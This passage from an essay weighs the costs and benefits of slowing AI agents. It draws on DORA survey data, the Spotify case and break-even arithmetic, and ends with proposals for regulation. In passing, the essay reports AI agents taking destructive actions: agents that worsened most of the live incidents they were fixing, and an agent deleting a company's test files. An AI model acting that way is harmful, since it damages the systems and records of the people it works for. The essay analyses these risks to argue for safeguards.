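DORA's findings on AI are less favourable to speed. In 2024, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% fall in stability, according to DX Coach's *AI Impact Brief*, which attributes the falls to larger changes. In the 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, AI use was no longer associated with lower throughput but was still associated with more instability, TechTarget reported. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability comes second.

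The effect varies between teams. *Announcing the 2025 DORA Report* (Harvey and DeBellis, 2025) says AI "amplifies what's already there", helping strong teams more than struggling ones. *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery* (Powell and Schmitt, 2026) reports a similar pattern in 28 million automated runs that build and test software. Average throughput rose by 59%, but nearly all of the gain went to the top teams.

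DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a sample calculation in which failed changes rise from 5% to 6% after a company adopts AI, costing it $344,000 in downtime, according to InfoQ (2026). The rise is an assumption, but it helps to show how a small change in the failure rate combines with higher volume. Suppose a team goes from 1,000 changes a month to 2,000. Failures would rise from 50 to 120, or 2.4 times as many. That is an exponent of about 1.3 per month and 0.3 per change, well below the 2 and 1 of the basic agent model. (It counts failures only, so it would be higher if each failure also did more damage.)

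Spotify faced an increase of this size when it more than doubled the number of code changes it merged each month, and it responded by improving its tests, monitoring and ability to undo changes, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Under the model, these safeguards are preferable to slowing down because they prevent faults or shorten the time before someone reverses them.

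A team may also lose less by slowing its agents than the number of changes they produce suggests. Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* reports that developers who used AI merged 98% more sets of changes, while their organisations' delivery measures stayed flat. Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams, so it benefits when companies worry about this gap. If the finding is right, much of the additional code was waiting for something else, such as review, and producing it more slowly would have had little effect on what those companies delivered.

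The DORA evidence concerns teams that usually test code before customers use it. It shows that fast releases can be safe when there are reliable checks between the developer and the live system. An agent with direct access to a live database has no such checks, so good results from software teams don't show that it is safe to let that agent run at full speed.

### Defenders who can't wait

Attackers won't slow their agents down, so a defender who slows theirs may suffer more harm than the slowdown prevents. When attackers are stealing passwords, for example, a security team needs to lock the affected accounts as quickly as possible.

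The break-even formula already includes this, because the cost of an hour's delay is the damage the attack does in that hour. If an attack costs $50,000 an hour and the other inputs stay the same, halving the speed of the defender's agent wouldn't be worthwhile until the agent took about 68 actions a second. People can also reverse many defensive actions, such as locking an account or disconnecting a computer, which lowers b and makes slowing even less worthwhile.

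But defenders' systems can also do great damage. CrowdStrike's faulty update was a security measure, and Bindschaedler's agents were trying to repair failures when they made 27 of 30 live incidents worse. A general exemption for security work would therefore cover some of the most dangerous agents. It makes more sense to let defenders' systems take reversible actions at full speed and to release their updates in stages, even if the first stage lasts only an hour.

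### Companies that slow down alone

A company that slows its agents while its rivals don't may lose customers, and it alone bears the cost of the delay. The pressure not to slow them is likely to grow as speed gets cheaper. Most companies had a good reason not to use fast mode when it cost six times the standard price, but that reason is much weaker at twice the standard price.

A company can avoid most of this delay by slowing only its most dangerous work, much as Richardson suggests for different parts of a program. Suppose a company's agents do 100 hours of work a week, and ten of those hours involve live customer records and account for 90% of the expected harm. Halving the speed of all the work would add 100 hours and prevent 50% of the harm, while halving the speed of only the dangerous work would add ten hours and prevent 45%.

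Selective limits don't help if the company has little reason to prevent the harm. At ten actions a second, halving the speed in the basic example prevents $1,080 of harm per hour of delay. If customers and other outsiders bear 80% of that harm, the company saves only $216. When an hour of delay costs $500, the company will keep its agents at full speed, even though slowing them would leave the company and outsiders $580 better off overall.

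Common rules are most useful in cases like this, because they stop a careless company from gaining an advantage over a careful one. US regulators did something similar when they made single-stock trading pauses apply on every exchange. Rules are much less necessary when a company bears its own losses, such as when its agent deletes the company's test files.

A single speed limit for all agents would be a poor rule, however, because it would slow harmless work, such as searching DNA databases, and still allow a single command to delete a company's records. Regulators could instead make companies pay for the damage their agents do to others, which would raise the company's saving in the example from $216 to the full $1,080 and let it choose the cheapest safeguard. That works only if victims can trace the damage to the agent and the company can afford to pay. For harm that is irreversible or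 too large for any company to cover, regulators would need to require specific safeguards in advance, such as a hold on large payments or a maximum stop time that companies have to show they can meet in drills.
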